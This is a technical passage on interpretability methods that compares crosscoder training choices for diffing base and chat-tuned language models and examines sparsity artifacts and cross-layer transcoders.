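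### Comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three groups, one for features shared by both models and one for features exclusive to each, with four to five thousand features in each exclusive group. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found the same three groups in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific features out of 16,384.

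The *crosscoder model diff replication* code scales each model's activations separately to an average norm of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 48 here. It includes the first token of each text when it estimates the average but drops that token from training. If the first token's norm were 310 times that of the other tokens in one model and 155 times in the other, ordinary tokens in 1,024-token texts would end up with norms 13% apart. The two Gemma models may well be more alike than that, but any mismatch would directly affect the relative decoder norms.

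Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure exclusivity with

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d^{base} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d^{base} \rVert)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm. A feature reaches 0.6, the upper limit for shared features, when its chat norm is 1.25 times its base norm. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat activations' larger norms shifted the whole histogram towards the chat side, and they interpret this as chat-tuning amplifying shared representations. Scaling each model's activations separately would remove such a uniform shift, which helps in finding new features but hides the amplification.

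Scale could matter more when the models are unrelated. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary five-layer model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Using cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3, they counted 3,226 features found only in the ordinary model and 910 found only in the other. In describing their methods, they do not mention putting the two models' activations on a common scale. If the ordinary model's activations were 1.67 times as long as the other's, a feature shared equally by both models would reach the 0.7 cut-off, so part of the gap between the counts may come from a difference in norms.

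### Features that only look exclusive

Even with well-matched scales, the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty pushes its base decoder norm to zero, as in the table of penalties above, where 0.30 became 0. The concept is then missing from the base model's reconstruction and remains in its reconstruction error.

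In latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction contains the concept, but other features supply it. Suppose a concept has norm one in both models. One shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the summed L1 penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature together also add 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature, even though it requires one active feature instead of two. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so not all of them are duplicates.

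Their diagnostic, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. It finds the multiple of the feature that best fits the base activations,

$$\beta^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{chat} - x^{base} \rVert^2$$

and divides it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. Fitting the base model's reconstruction error instead of its activations detects complete shrinkage, and fitting its reconstruction detects latent decoupling.

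Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Features with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Features with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

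Two-thirds of the features labelled chat-only in the L1 crosscoder were substantially present in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer features labelled chat-only, but a larger number passed the strict tests. BatchTopK does not penalize decoder norms, and it limits the number of active features, so splitting a concept into two features uses more of that limit. The two crosscoders also started from different decoder norms, 0.05 and 1, so the objective was not the only difference between them.

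Across five pairs of models, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the exclusive features found with L1 were false, compared with at most 13.4% with BatchTopK. But in two of those pairs BatchTopK found no exclusive features, so its score of zero there is uninformative.

A causal test supports the diagnosis. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. With either crosscoder, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap on the first few response tokens. With BatchTopK, the half of the candidate features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, Δ did not identify the features that mattered. The two crosscoders captured about the same information, but only the BatchTopK crosscoder's decoder norms showed which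 model each feature belonged to.

Separate scaling does not seem to prevent these errors. Minder and colleagues found even stronger signs of complete shrinkage in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, which scaled each model separately. Replacing the sum with the joint norm in BatchTopK's ranking didn't produce more chat-specific features either. The L1 penalty on the norms therefore looks like the main cause.

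Limited dictionary size causes another problem for exclusive features. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoders, they were active about ten times as often as shared features and often responded to unrelated things. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to be active more often to be worth a dictionary entry. In synthetic data, the difference disappeared when the dictionary had many more entries than there were true features.

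To fix this, they reserved some features for shared content and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty to them. Chaudhari and colleagues needed a ratio of about 0.7 for their two independently trained models, so the setting does not transfer between comparisons.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs). Each feature reads the MLP input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these features to trace circuits, the chains of steps a model takes to reach an answer.

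*Cross-Layer TopK* scales the MLP inputs and outputs of every layer to an expected norm of $\sqrt{n}$ and keeps the 360 highest-scoring features per token across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. A feature's score is its activation times the joint norm of its decoder vectors. This score suits squared error because, if the features' contributions are at right angles, dropping a feature adds the square of its score to the error. Summing the norms instead would rank a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers (sum 4) above one that writes a vector of length 3 to a single layer (sum 3), even though, at an activation of 1, the first removes 4 units of squared error and the second removes 9.

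Of the 360 places, the layers receive between 0.90 (layer 36) and 14.36 (layer 16). In layers 5 to 27, the allocation closely follows how hard each layer is to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's places and its error when every layer gets ten. At the two ends of the network, the allocation depends more on the design. A feature in layer 1 that writes equally to all 36 layers scores six times as high as a layer-36 feature with the same activation and the same norm per layer. Layer 3 therefore received 13.8 places although it is easy to reconstruct, so these L0 values are not counts of the concepts in each layer.

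The preference for features that write to many layers can also lead a transcoder to misrepresent the computation. Suppose one feature triggers another a layer later, and each writes a vector of length 1. A transcoder can represent both steps, or it can omit the second feature and have the first write both vectors. The faithful version has a penalty of 2 under either norm. The shortcut also has a penalty of 2 under the sum, but only 1.41 under the joint norm, and it uses one fewer active feature. The joint norm therefore favors the shortcut.

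*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows such shortcuts in a small logical model whose true circuits are known. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. An earlier post on the same work found that common sparsity penalties can encourage this replacement, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

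Summing the decoder norms across layers would remove the lower penalty on shortcuts, but it may not change much else. In an informal experiment with transcoders for Qwen 3, switching to the sum made little difference to the distribution of L0 across layers. It did widen the range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside a tanh penalty harder to set. That fits the arithmetic, since a feature that writes equally to 36 layers has six times the joint norm of one that writes to a single layer with the same strength, but 36 times the summed norm. A single constant therefore has to cover a much wider range of sizes.
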